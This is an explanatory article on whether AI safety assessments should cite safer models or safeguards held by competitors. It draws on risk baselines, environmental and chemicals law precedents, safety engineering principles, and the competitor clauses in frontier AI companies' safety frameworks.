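# Citing safer alternatives held by other parties in AI safety assessments

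## What is an outside alternative, and where does it enter a safety assessment?

A safety assessment is a document that states how dangerous an AI system is, the evidence for that, and whether the system is safe enough to build, use or release. The assessor, meaning whoever writes the assessment, is today usually the developer. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, assess their own products. An outside alternative is a model or safety method that may be safer than the one being assessed and is held by a party the assessor does not control. For example, a company may know or suspect that a competitor has a better-behaved model or a better way of keeping a model in check. There appears to be no settled standard for whether an assessment should mention such an alternative.

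Companies also cite competitors for the opposite purpose, arguing that strict safeguards on their own model would achieve little because a rival's model is more dangerous. Both arguments depend on a comparison with a system the author usually cannot examine from the inside.

### Who writes an assessment, and who reads it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one company's procedure in detail. It is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the text, and colleagues look for weak points. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then approve the text and pass it to the board and to an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The public receives a redacted version, from which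 the company has removed passages, for instance to protect trade secrets or keep dangerous information from spreading.

An independent external reviewer may read a fuller version of the assessment than the public sees and comment on it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used non-public material from Anthropic to review one section of the company's February 2026 assessment. In that section, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, and METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. But Anthropic's policy gives a reviewer access only to Anthropic's own material, and nothing in the procedure lets the reviewer or Anthropic examine a competitor's systems.

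Safety assessments come in several forms. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model, particularly its results on tests for dangerous capabilities. A Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, covers the company's activities as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the series, included models that the company ran only internally, and it assessed the models' capabilities together with the mitigations around them. A mitigation is any measure that lowers risk, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

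*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. A system card, by contrast, is mostly a record of findings. Whoever writes a safety case has to state the safety objectives, argue that the system meets them, supply the evidence and say under what conditions the argument holds. They treat the system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. British nuclear operators adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*).

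A developer can do more with an outside alternative if work on the safety case starts early. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have mostly written safety cases about the decision to release, whereas engineers in other industries maintain a case from early development until they retire the system. A developer who starts at the design stage can still copy a better method found elsewhere. By the week of release, the developer can often only delay or report that the better method exists.

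### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

Absolute risk is the whole risk a system poses, regardless of what other systems exist. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to a stated baseline, the situation the assessor compares it with (such as a world without AI models or one with today's rival models).

In an invented example, eight attackers a year use an AI model to carry out a successful cyberattack. Three would have succeeded without any AI, four would have failed without AI but succeeded with a rival's model already on sale, and one needed this particular model.

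| What the assessor counts | Attacks per year |
|---|---|
| Absolute risk: every successful attack that uses the model | 8 |
| Marginal risk against a world without AI models | 5 |
| Marginal risk against a world with today's rival models | 1 |

The model is the same in every row. Readers learn very little if an assessor reports "one attack a year" without the baseline.

Assessors choose different baselines. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model as baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without language models, estimated largely from historical frequencies and case studies. It adds that the approach applies differently to loss of control, where AI creates the danger and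 there is no earlier level to measure from. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that if the baseline includes existing AI systems, it is unclear whether the company's own earlier models belong in it or only those of its competitors.

The same paper recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This advice also applies to comparisons between companies, since "half as many incidents as our rival" could mean one fewer incident or ten thousand fewer.

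A baseline that includes rival models changes as rivals release new ones. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model adds one successful attack a year. Every company can truthfully report a marginal risk of one attack, because its baseline includes the earlier models, yet the yearly total has risen by ten. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that developers don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the danger a "boiling frog" dynamic. Companies can guard against it by publishing the absolute figure alongside the marginal one, so that readers can see the total rise.

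Anthropic has used the word "absolute" for two different risks. In its current policy, it means the risk left over after mitigations, which older risk management calls residual risk. In the February 2026 Risk Report, it meant the risk that would exist across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This second quantity is useful, but it describes a hypothetical industry, so an assessor could be badly wrong about it while being right about the system being assessed.

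### Kinds of outside alternative

An outside alternative must do roughly the same job as the model being assessed. A model that refuses every request is very safe, but no customer would accept it in place of a working assistant. "Safer" must also refer to a particular harm, since one model can be better than another at refusing to help with weapons but worse at telling its user the truth. Because the definition uses the words "may be safer", it also covers cases where the assessor only suspects that the alternative is safer, which are probably the most common.

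An assessor's options depend first on whether the alternative is a model or a method. A rival's model is a finished product with its own strengths and faults. A method, such as a way of training a model to be honest, may or may not work in the assessor's own system.

How thoroughly an assessor can inspect another party's model also depends on access. With open weights, meaning that the developer lets others download the model itself, the assessor can run any test it likes. Many commercial models are available only through a public interface, where an outsider can send requests and read the answers. Outsiders have no access at all to some models. The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that Anthropic had built an unreleased model, "Model 2", more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE reported. A competitor has no means of testing whether that model is also safer than its own product.

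The remaining question is who can adopt the alternative. The developer may be able to license or imitate it. Customers may be able to switch to it even if the developer cannot obtain it. Or it may still be in its owner's laboratory, unavailable to anyone else.

| Outside alternative | Model or method? | What the assessor can inspect | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's open-weight model | Model | The model itself | Developer, if the licence allows; customers |
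| A rival's commercial assistant | Model | Its answers, and published documents | Customers, by switching |
| A published safety technique | Method | The description, sometimes the code | Developer, by imitation |
| A rival's secret safeguard | Method | At most its effect on the product | Customers, by switching to the rival's product |
| A rival's unreleased model | Model | Only what the rival discloses | Nobody outside the rival yet |

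The rows can overlap. A company may publish the idea behind a safeguard but keep the details of its own version secret. A competitor can then imitate the idea without knowing whether the result is as good.

### Where the comparison enters

Outside alternatives play no part in some safety standards. For example, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which a system poses unacceptable risk if it has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Whether a system passes this test does not depend on how safe its rivals are.

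Most frontier assessments are less strict than this, and the comparison can enter early. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model brings heightened marginal risk and is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". On that reasoning, a framework may exclude a risk before anyone has measured it, because comparable tools exist. An assessor may also use a rival as the baseline for the risks it does measure.

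An author could mention a safer rival when discussing mitigations, by noting that a better mitigation exists elsewhere, and again when weighing risks against benefits. Anthropic has committed to explaining in each Risk Report whether its models' benefits justify their risks. If customers could get much the same benefit from a safer product, that benefit should count less in favour of the riskier one. An external reviewer could also raise the point, since Anthropic asks its reviewers to recommend further ways to reduce risk.

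Citing a safer rival holds a system to a stricter standard, because readers learn that less risk is achievable and can ask why this system carries more. Citing a less safe rival has the opposite effect. Company policies contain clauses of both kinds, but their terminology favors the lenient use. Anthropic defines "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in view of the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose. That definition excludes comparisons that make Anthropic's systems look worse.

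Older industries offer a precedent for the stricter use. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB (French initials for "globally at least as good"), a principle of European transport regulation under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

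The lenient argument has some force, though. In the invented cyberattack case, a perfect filter on the new model would prevent only one attack a year if the other seven attackers used their other means. The argument is much weaker for accidents and misbehaviour that harm a system's own users. Williams and colleagues observe that harm from bad health advice is likely to grow with the number of people using a model. People who receive bad advice were not looking for it and will not go to another company to get it. Pointing to a worse rival therefore does very little to excuse such harms. A better rival still matters a good deal, because each customer who switches to it is safer.

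### Companies A and B

In an invented example, company A is assessing its AI assistant before release. Its staff believe that company B's rival assistant less often misleads users or takes actions they did not ask for. A knows B's assistant only through its public interface and the documents B has published. A has no access to the weights, the training process, B's internal monitoring or the passages B removed from its assessments.

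So A may have noticed a difference without knowing its cause. B might have a better training method, or a filter that catches bad answers before they reach the user. A's staff may also have happened to try requests that B handles well. The later discussion of how to estimate a rival's safety includes the numbers that would help decide between these explanations.

A therefore faces two outside alternatives. One is B's assistant, which A cannot offer as its own but which A's customers could start using immediately. The other is the method B used, if there is one, which A might copy if it knew what it was. A's draft assessment describes the company's own tests and mitigations and concludes that the remaining risk is low, without mentioning B.

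## Should an assessment mention a safer option that its author cannot adopt?

Company A's draft could be accurate in every line and still mislead a hospital that is about to buy an assistant. The hospital would learn that A considers the remaining risk low, but not that A's own staff think B's assistant behaves better. The authors may feel that this comparison is not theirs to make, since A can adopt neither B's assistant nor B's method, but the hospital could buy B's assistant instead.

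There is a good case for mentioning the safer option. Much the same question has come up in older fields such as environmental review and chemicals law, where the answers mostly favor mentioning it, although some of the rules in those fields would work badly for AI.

### What readers gain from the comparison

Readers of an assessment often have more options than its author. Customers can switch products. A regulator can ask B how its safeguards work, or press the whole industry to adopt them. A's board can postpone the release, try to buy a licence from B, or pay for research to match B's safeguards. If a draft covers only the options open to A's engineers, readers can judge whether the engineers did their best. But most readers want to know whether to use or allow the system, and that depends partly on the alternatives available to them.

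A claim that a system is "as safe as possible" means little without a comparison, because it could mean possible for its developer, with the methods and weeks it had left, or possible for anyone. Suppose an assistant deletes a file without permission once in every 10,000 tasks. That rate looks careful if all other assistants do it once in 1,000 tasks, but careless if one of them does it once in a million, even though the developer may have tried equally hard in both cases.

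Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, not merely because the test aircraft stayed in the air. They want AI developers to justify their decisions in the same way, for example before they build a system that performs better but whose reasoning is harder to follow. This argument extends to rivals' methods, because it is difficult to justify a choice without describing the alternatives. If A's safeguards are weaker than B's, readers should learn whether A rejected an expensive method, and why, or never had access to it.

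### Objections

One objection is that a safety case has to show that a system is acceptable, regardless of how it compares with its rivals. Habli and colleagues quote a British defence standard under which a system need only be "acceptably safe" for its particular use and setting. A brake that fails too often is unacceptable even if every other brake is worse. If a rival's next release could turn a developer's pass into a fail, the developer would never know what standard to build to.

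The objection is right about the verdict. If A's assistant stays below a set risk limit, A passes, whatever B does. But A can report both that its assistant passes and that a better one seems to exist, and the hospital can use both facts. The objection also assumes that someone can say how much risk is acceptable. For many of the harms in AI assessments, nobody has a convincing figure, so a comparison may be the best guide available. EU chemicals law considers alternatives in this situation, as the pigments case below illustrates.

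Another worry is that comparisons with unseen systems are guesswork. Williams and colleagues note that companies keep some mitigations secret for competitive or security reasons, and appear to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own mitigations. An outsider who watches a model's behaviour may also miss measures that the developer took before deployment. A's opinion of B might therefore be worth very little.

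But Williams and colleagues are writing about companies that use such comparisons to weaken their own safeguards, so a mistake removes a protection. If A mistakenly writes that B's assistant seems safer, all of A's safeguards stay in place. The hospital might still switch to a worse product, so A should state its evidence and claim no more than the evidence supports. Leaving out rivals can also mislead, because readers will probably assume that A knows of nothing better when its staff believe otherwise.

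Inviting companies to discuss their rivals could also backfire, because a company can usually find a worse rival and use it as an excuse. Williams and colleagues give the analogy of a worker who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

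An assessment can meet this objection by holding A to a higher standard when a rival is safer, but never to a lower one when a rival is more dangerous. A company that finds no safer rival might also present this as proof that its own system is safe. That would prove very little, since every system in the field may be too dangerous.

Finally, a duty to discuss alternatives can become a formality. Habli and colleagues note that after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, a review warned that safety cases could become a bureaucratic exercise. An assessor could likewise name five alternatives in one paragraph without examining any of them. The US government did almost exactly that in 1971, and the courts did not accept it.

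### Environmental review in the United States

In 1971 the US Department of the Interior planned to lease almost 380,000 acres of seabed, mostly off eastern Louisiana, to oil and gas companies. The National Environmental Policy Act required it to publish a detailed statement of the environmental effects and of the alternatives. The department wrote a 67-page statement listing eight other ways of supplying energy, including an end to the quotas on imported oil, but said that analysing their environmental effects was "beyond the scope of this statement". Three conservation groups sued, and a district court halted the sale.

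On appeal in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Morton* (1972), the government argued that an agency need only discuss alternatives it can adopt itself, and that the Interior Department had no power over import quotas. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because the department's statement would go to Congress and the President, who could change the quotas and needed to know the environmental effects of both options. The government's lawyers also suggested in court that the department had assumed extra imports would do no environmental harm. The court found that this did not make up for the omission. If the department believed that, it should have said so in the statement, where others could examine it.

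The court limited the duty. An agency has to supply enough information for a reasoned choice, but it may refer to other people's studies instead of doing its own, and it does not have to conduct a "crystal ball" inquiry. The department did not have to discuss oil shale, tar sands and geothermal energy further, because they would contribute little before 1980 and it was trying to cover a shortage in the mid-1970s. Agencies could also ignore options as remote as the repeal of the antitrust laws. But they had to consider options that would meet only part of the need, since these might allow a smaller sale with less damage.

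Judge MacKinnon, who dissented in part, thought the majority had misjudged who the statement's readers were. In his view it was mainly for the officials reviewing the sale, who needed only realistic alternatives that would be available by the time they had to act. He feared that statements would otherwise grow without limit, and he had some reason to. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1972), the ruling would have required a full-scale review of federal energy policy before the sale could proceed.

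That review never took place, because the Secretary of the Interior withdrew the sale. Leaving out an alternative had caused a delay. The court did not rule that imported oil was better, and the department could still have chosen to lease the seabed after writing a fuller statement.

The duty has since become much weaker. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations that required agencies to include reasonable alternatives outside their own jurisdiction. It dropped that requirement in 2020, and in 2024 it only permitted agencies to include such alternatives. In 2025 it withdrew the regulations. The statute is still in force, and since a 2023 amendment it has called for a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and that meet the purpose and need of the proposal. The agency defines that purpose, so a narrow definition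 can exclude many alternatives before anyone compares them.

Also in 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. It held that the agency that approved a planned railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies, including on how widely they look for feasible alternatives, and said that a flawed statement does not necessarily cancel a project's approval. The Court did not overrule *Morton*, but an agency that leaves out an outside alternative today faces much less legal risk than the Interior Department did.

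The reasoning in *Morton* matters more for AI than the ruling's current legal force. The judges asked what the readers of the statement could do. If readers can choose an option that the author cannot, they need to know about it, even after a regulator stops requiring the author to mention it.

### Chemicals in the European Union

The REACH Regulation of 2006, which governs chemicals in the EU, goes further. It lists substances of very high concern that companies may not sell or use without an authorisation. All applicants must analyse the alternatives, including their risks and whether substitution is technically and economically feasible.

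Under REACH, an applicant can obtain an authorisation by either of two routes. If it shows that the risk is adequately controlled, the European Commission must grant the authorisation, even if a better substance exists. Otherwise, the Commission may grant one only if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative. Substances for which scientists cannot establish a safe level of exposure always take the second route. REACH therefore uses an absolute limit where science can supply one and a comparison with alternatives where it can't. On the second route, the lack of an alternative does not by itself justify an authorisation, because the benefits must still outweigh the risk.

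The leading case concerned two lead pigments, a yellow and a red, which can cause cancer and harm reproduction. Painters valued them for their brightness and durability on steel bridges, cranes and road markings. In 2013, a company called DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling them for six uses. Scientists could not establish a safe level, so the decision depended on the pigments' benefits and the alternatives to them. The European Chemicals Agency invited comments from outsiders, and manufacturers, users of the pigments, governments and campaign groups responded. Two EU countries and Norway later reported that nobody there used the pigments in yellow road paint. One of the EU countries had banned this use 20 years earlier.

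The Commission granted the authorisation anyway in 2016. It allowed the pigments only where no alternative could perform well enough, and required the companies using them to report the following year on whether that was the case. Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in *Commission v Sweden* (2021).

The judges' main objection was that the Commission had authorised the pigments before asking about substitutes, when it should first have satisfied itself that none was available. The applicant must show that there is no substitute, and the Commission must refuse authorisation if more than negligible doubt remains. The Commission complained that this standard was impossible to meet because new information can always overturn an assessment. The Court replied that the standard did not require absolute certainty.

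The Commission also claimed that it had rejected the substitutes on the market because they performed less well, and that it had been free to refuse any loss of performance. The Court replied that such a threshold would have been unlawful because it would block the substitution that the regulation exists to promote. In AI, A could always make the same excuse by finding some task at which B's assistant is slightly worse and declaring that it is not a real alternative.

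In *A Fresh Coat of Paint on the Analysis of Alternatives* (2019), their reading of the General Court's judgment, the campaign groups ClientEarth and ChemSec concluded that outsiders, including the applicant's rivals, need not prove that a substitute works. If outsiders raise serious doubts, the applicant has to answer them. The expert committee must also reach its own conclusion rather than just list each side's claims. Both groups want stricter chemicals law, but their reading of the burden of proof agrees with what the Court of Justice later confirmed.

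The Commission then re-examined the evidence and reached the opposite result. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022) relied on detailed submissions from other paint producers and their customers, who reported that substitutes were already on sale and in use for the same purposes. It also noted that companies in some member states had managed without the lead pigments for decades. The Commission refused the authorisation because the applicant had left serious doubts unresolved. It did not establish that a substitute would work in every case.

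More than eight years had passed since the application, and the company could keep selling the pigments for most of that time. The Court of Justice kept the annulled authorisation in force until the new decision, because the transitional rules would otherwise have allowed sales without the authorisation's tonnage limits. Overlooking an alternative at the start can leave people exposed to a risk for years, even if the authorities eventually correct the mistake.

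REACH also covers cases where a safer option exists but the author cannot adopt it. The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), a note on the General Court's judgment, distinguishes alternatives that are "available in general" from those that are feasible for the applicant. To be available in general, a substitute must be safer, technically and economically feasible in the EU, and obtainable in sufficient quantity. A substance still in research does not qualify, even at an advanced stage. If a substitute meets these criteria but the applicant cannot use it, the Commission may still grant an authorisation, provided the benefits outweigh the risk. The applicant must then submit a substitution plan with a list of actions and a timetable for switching.

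Under REACH, an applicant may therefore say that it cannot use a safer alternative, but it must then explain how it will become able to. Officials do not always hold companies to this. The European Parliament asked the Commission to withdraw a later draft authorisation because the applicants had called the available alternatives infeasible without giving enough economic information or a substitution plan.

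Mentioning a safer product also affects the companies that make it. In *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), the Swedish Chemicals Agency welcomed the first ruling as good news for firms already working on less dangerous substances, and one of its officers commented that firms should benefit from being ahead. If assessments may not overlook B's better safeguards, B has more reason to invest in them.

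### Safety engineering

British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the classic explanation, from the mining case *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the mine owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if the burden is somewhat greater than the harm it would prevent.

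The employer must look for safer methods. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer on trial for breaching the duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did, so it can be convicted for missing a safer method. It must also look beyond its own premises, because the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, expects employers to follow at least the recognised good practice in their field. If other companies openly use a better guard on the same machine, an employer will struggle to argue that the guard is impracticable.

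But the employer only has to consider what it could put into practice. Under such a rule, A would have to consider a published AI safety technique but not a secret one, which it couldn't obtain. ALARP is a good test of how hard a developer has tried, but it gives A no reason to tell the hospital about B's assistant, the option that matters most to the customer.

Under GAMAB, the transport principle of "globally at least as good", the builder of a new system must find an equivalent existing one, which may belong to someone else, and compare the two. If the builder fails to show that its design is at least as good, the authorities can refuse to let the line open.

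The European railway standard EN 50126 is concerned with overall risk. A new metro may have more door accidents than the old one if it has sufficiently fewer collisions, because both kinds of accident can go into one count of deaths and injuries. AI assistants have no such count. If A's assistant is better at refusing requests about weapons and B's is better at telling the truth, there is no agreed way to combine the two and decide which assistant is safer overall. Someone assessing an AI assistant would therefore do better to compare one harm at a time.

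GAMAB also allows a new railway to be dangerous if existing railways are equally dangerous. ALARP is stricter in that situation because it requires cheap precautions even if no competitor takes them. An AI developer that cited a rival in the spirit of GAMAB would still need to tell readers what it could have done better by itself.

### Product liability

In a product liability case, a court decides after someone has suffered harm whether the maker must pay. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the US rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many but not all state courts follow. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced the foreseeable risks by adopting a "reasonable alternative design" and without it the product was not reasonably safe.

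The injured person has to look for the safer alternative. It need not have been on sale, but it must have been reasonably achievable when the maker sold the product. A competitor's product can serve as the example if it does much the same job with less risk at a comparable cost. If B's assistant met that description, it could support a claim by someone whom A's assistant had harmed. A might reply that it could not reasonably have used a method that B kept secret. In any case, A would have had no duty to publish a comparison before the accident and would only have risked paying damages afterwards.

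EU law protects the maker more on this point. Under Article 7 of Directive (EU) 2024/2853, whether a product is defective depends mainly on whether it provides the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court cannot find it defective solely because a better product is already on the market or appears later. The previous directive, from 1985, applied this rule only to better products that appeared later. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

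Because the directive says "sole reason", a court could presumably still treat B's assistant as one piece of evidence about how much safety users can expect. The directive also doesn't justify leaving B out of a safety assessment, since it covers when A owes compensation, not how a customer should choose between two assistants. If anything, it makes it easier for A to be honest, because A would not lose a case merely by acknowledging that B's product was better.

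### What carries over to AI

The central reason in *Morton* applies to any assessment whose readers can do things its author can't. A public assessment reaches customers, regulators and investors, and several of them can act on learning that B has a safer assistant. Judge MacKinnon's narrower view suits a note from A's engineers to a manager who can only approve this week's update or send it back, because a survey of the market would waste the manager's time. An assessment for the board or the public should still include the comparison.

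The REACH test for availability also works well here. B's assistant is on sale, customers can use it now, and it does roughly the same job, so A should discuss it. A should give a rumour about B's unreleased model a sentence at most, because nobody can choose that model yet. A should not dismiss B's assistant because it performs slightly worse. If A concedes that B is ahead but cannot adopt B's method, it can borrow the idea of a substitution plan and set out what it will do to narrow the gap, and by when. For example, A could test a published technique that might have the same effect, or ask B about a licence.

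The regimes differ on what should happen when nobody can determine whether the alternative is safer, which will usually be the case with AI.

| Regime | Who has to produce the facts | What follows if they stay unclear |
|---|---|---|
| US environmental review under *Morton* | The agency | It may leave out the effects of remote and speculative options |
| REACH, where there is no safe level | The applicant | The Commission refuses the authorisation |
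| ALARP | The employer | A court can convict the employer |
| GAMAB | The builder of the new system | The authorities can refuse to let it open |
| US product liability | The injured person | The claim fails |
| EU product liability | The injured person | The claim usually fails, unless the maker withheld evidence that a court had ordered it to disclose |

Copying the REACH rule into AI unchanged would be a mistake. If A had to prove that no safer assistant existed before releasing its own, B could delay the release by hinting at excellent safeguards and declining to describe them. In the pigments case, the substitutes were paints on the open market, and their makers and buyers volunteered details. A can't compel B to do the same. A's procedure also has no equivalent of the Commission, since A's own executives approve the release.

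A duty to report what A knows avoids this problem. A would have to say that B's assistant appears to mislead users less often, describe the tests behind that impression and admit what it could not check. It could then release its own product without settling the comparison. This is closer to *Morton*, where the department had to inform the decision-makers but could still go ahead. The duty is weak by the standards of REACH, and a company could comply and still release the worse product, but the hospital would at least know to ask B for a quotation.

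AI systems also change much faster than pigments. A paint that worked on a bridge in 1995 will work on the next bridge, but B may change its assistant, for better or worse, the day after A tests it. A comparison therefore needs a date and a version, and it is out of date within months. The REACH process takes years, as the pigments case shows.

The rule is also harder to apply to products with many uses. According to ClientEarth's reading of the 2019 judgment, an applicant that defines its uses loosely takes a risk, because doubt about the alternatives for one use can undermine the application for all of them. An AI assistant has thousands of uses, and for almost any assistant, another performs some task more safely, so a strict version of the rule would apply to almost every product on the market. A sensible adaptation is to name the use being compared. A might report that B's assistant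 seems less likely to mislead patients who ask about medicines, but not compare the two at writing software if A has not examined that use.

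## What have AI companies promised about competitors' safeguards?

Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better than Anthropic's own and would cost about as much to adopt. The promise doesn't require Anthropic to tell anyone which competitor is ahead. Most companies that mention rivals in their safety frameworks instead allow themselves to relax a safeguard, or to rate a model as less dangerous, because of what rivals have already released.

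These policies are voluntary and companies can rewrite them. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026.

### The promise to match a better safeguard

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy explains what the company will do in three situations.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Will it delay its own models? |
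|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All leading competitors are safe | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it matches them |
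| One competitor has a better mitigation | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed its performance | Not necessarily |

Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. In February 2026, the company judged that its best model was far from automating research to that extent. For models below that level, only the promise to match a single better mitigation applies.

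Even above it, the two stronger promises leave a large gap, because neither applies in a close race against competitors whose safeguards vary in quality. If five competitors had highly capable models and four of them had excellent safeguards, the fifth company's carelessness would release Anthropic from its promise to match the others overall. Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads lapses once it no longer believes its lead is significant. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and in April 2026 it amended the policy to make clear that it may pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but it has not promised to pause in those situations.

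The promise to match a better mitigation comes closest to treating a safer rival as a reason to do more. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis of the 2026 rewrite, Williams and Freund call the promise a valuable addition that supports a "race to the top" and encourage other companies to copy it. However, its conditions are demanding, and they would apply to company A if it adopted the same policy.

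A's staff believe that B's assistant misleads users less often. The promise covers only the risks a company has prioritized. For Anthropic, these are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The promise would not cover a safeguard that stops an assistant from giving a hospital wrong information about a drug. It presumably would not cover better protection against cyberattacks either, since Williams and Freund note that the rewrite removed the policy's references to cyber operations.

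A's evidence would also be too weak, because A has seen only that B's assistant behaves better, and the policy requires strong evidence that B has put a better mitigation in place. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the three situations has arisen, and will then have to use its judgement. It hopes that other developers will invest in demonstrations of safety that outsiders can follow. B could therefore trigger the promise by publishing good tests of its safeguard, if it wanted its rival to catch up.

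The condition on cost is also odd, because it compares A's cost with B's rather than with the harm that the safeguard would prevent. Suppose a monitoring system costs B $2 million a year but would cost A $10 million because A's products work differently. A could decline to adopt it, even if it would greatly reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A British employer in the same position could refuse only if the $10 million were grossly disproportionate to the risk. A would also have to guess at B's costs, which B has no reason to publish.

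If A did meet all the conditions, it would have to aim for the same performance, but it could use its own methods. It would not have to delay a release in the meantime or tell the public about B. Anthropic's Risk Reports must include any other considerations "material to our risk analysis", and a rival's better safeguard might qualify, but Anthropic decides what is material. The hospital could buy A's assistant without learning that A was trying to catch up with B.

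### Anthropic's duties when it cites its rivals' risks

Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with competitors only when Anthropic has determined that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and when it is justifying its decision to go ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis.

The Risk Report must then include a "competitive landscape analysis" of what Anthropic knows about how its present and future models and mitigations compare with its competitors'. Anthropic must explain how the comparison affected its assessment and what benefits continuing would bring. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

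If the marginal argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report rather than only receive it. The policy doesn't specify when an argument that partly justifies a decision plays a major role in it, so the executives have some room to avoid a vote.

An honest landscape analysis would include any rival safeguard that was better than Anthropic's. Readers would therefore be most likely to learn about a safer rival from a report in which Anthropic argues that rivals make its risks matter less. A company does not have to compare its system with rivals' systems if it considers its own safe enough on its merits. The duty to compare would not apply to A's draft, which concludes that the remaining risk is low.

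In every Risk Report, Anthropic must also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems. This rule partly addresses the "boiling frog" problem, because readers would learn that the total risk was high, but it does nothing to lower that risk.

### Clauses that let companies do less

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, compared the safety frameworks in force in October 2025. Thirteen organisations had published one. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to measuring risk against competitors' models.

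OpenAI had the most detailed clause, added to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. OpenAI could lower the safeguards it requires for its own models in a given area if another developer released a system with capabilities in that area that OpenAI classes as "High" or "Critical", without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

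Remaining more protective than a rival is a weak limit by itself. If OpenAI's filter stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could replace its filter with one that stopped 41% and still meet that condition. The main limit is OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

Anthropic had a similar clause until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government authorities. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that ordinary competition could trigger it. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world.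 Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but the new version still allowed it to adjust the security around a model if other publicly available models had similar capabilities and weaker security. This is partly reasonable, because protecting a model's weights from theft achieves little if thieves can download an equally dangerous model for free.

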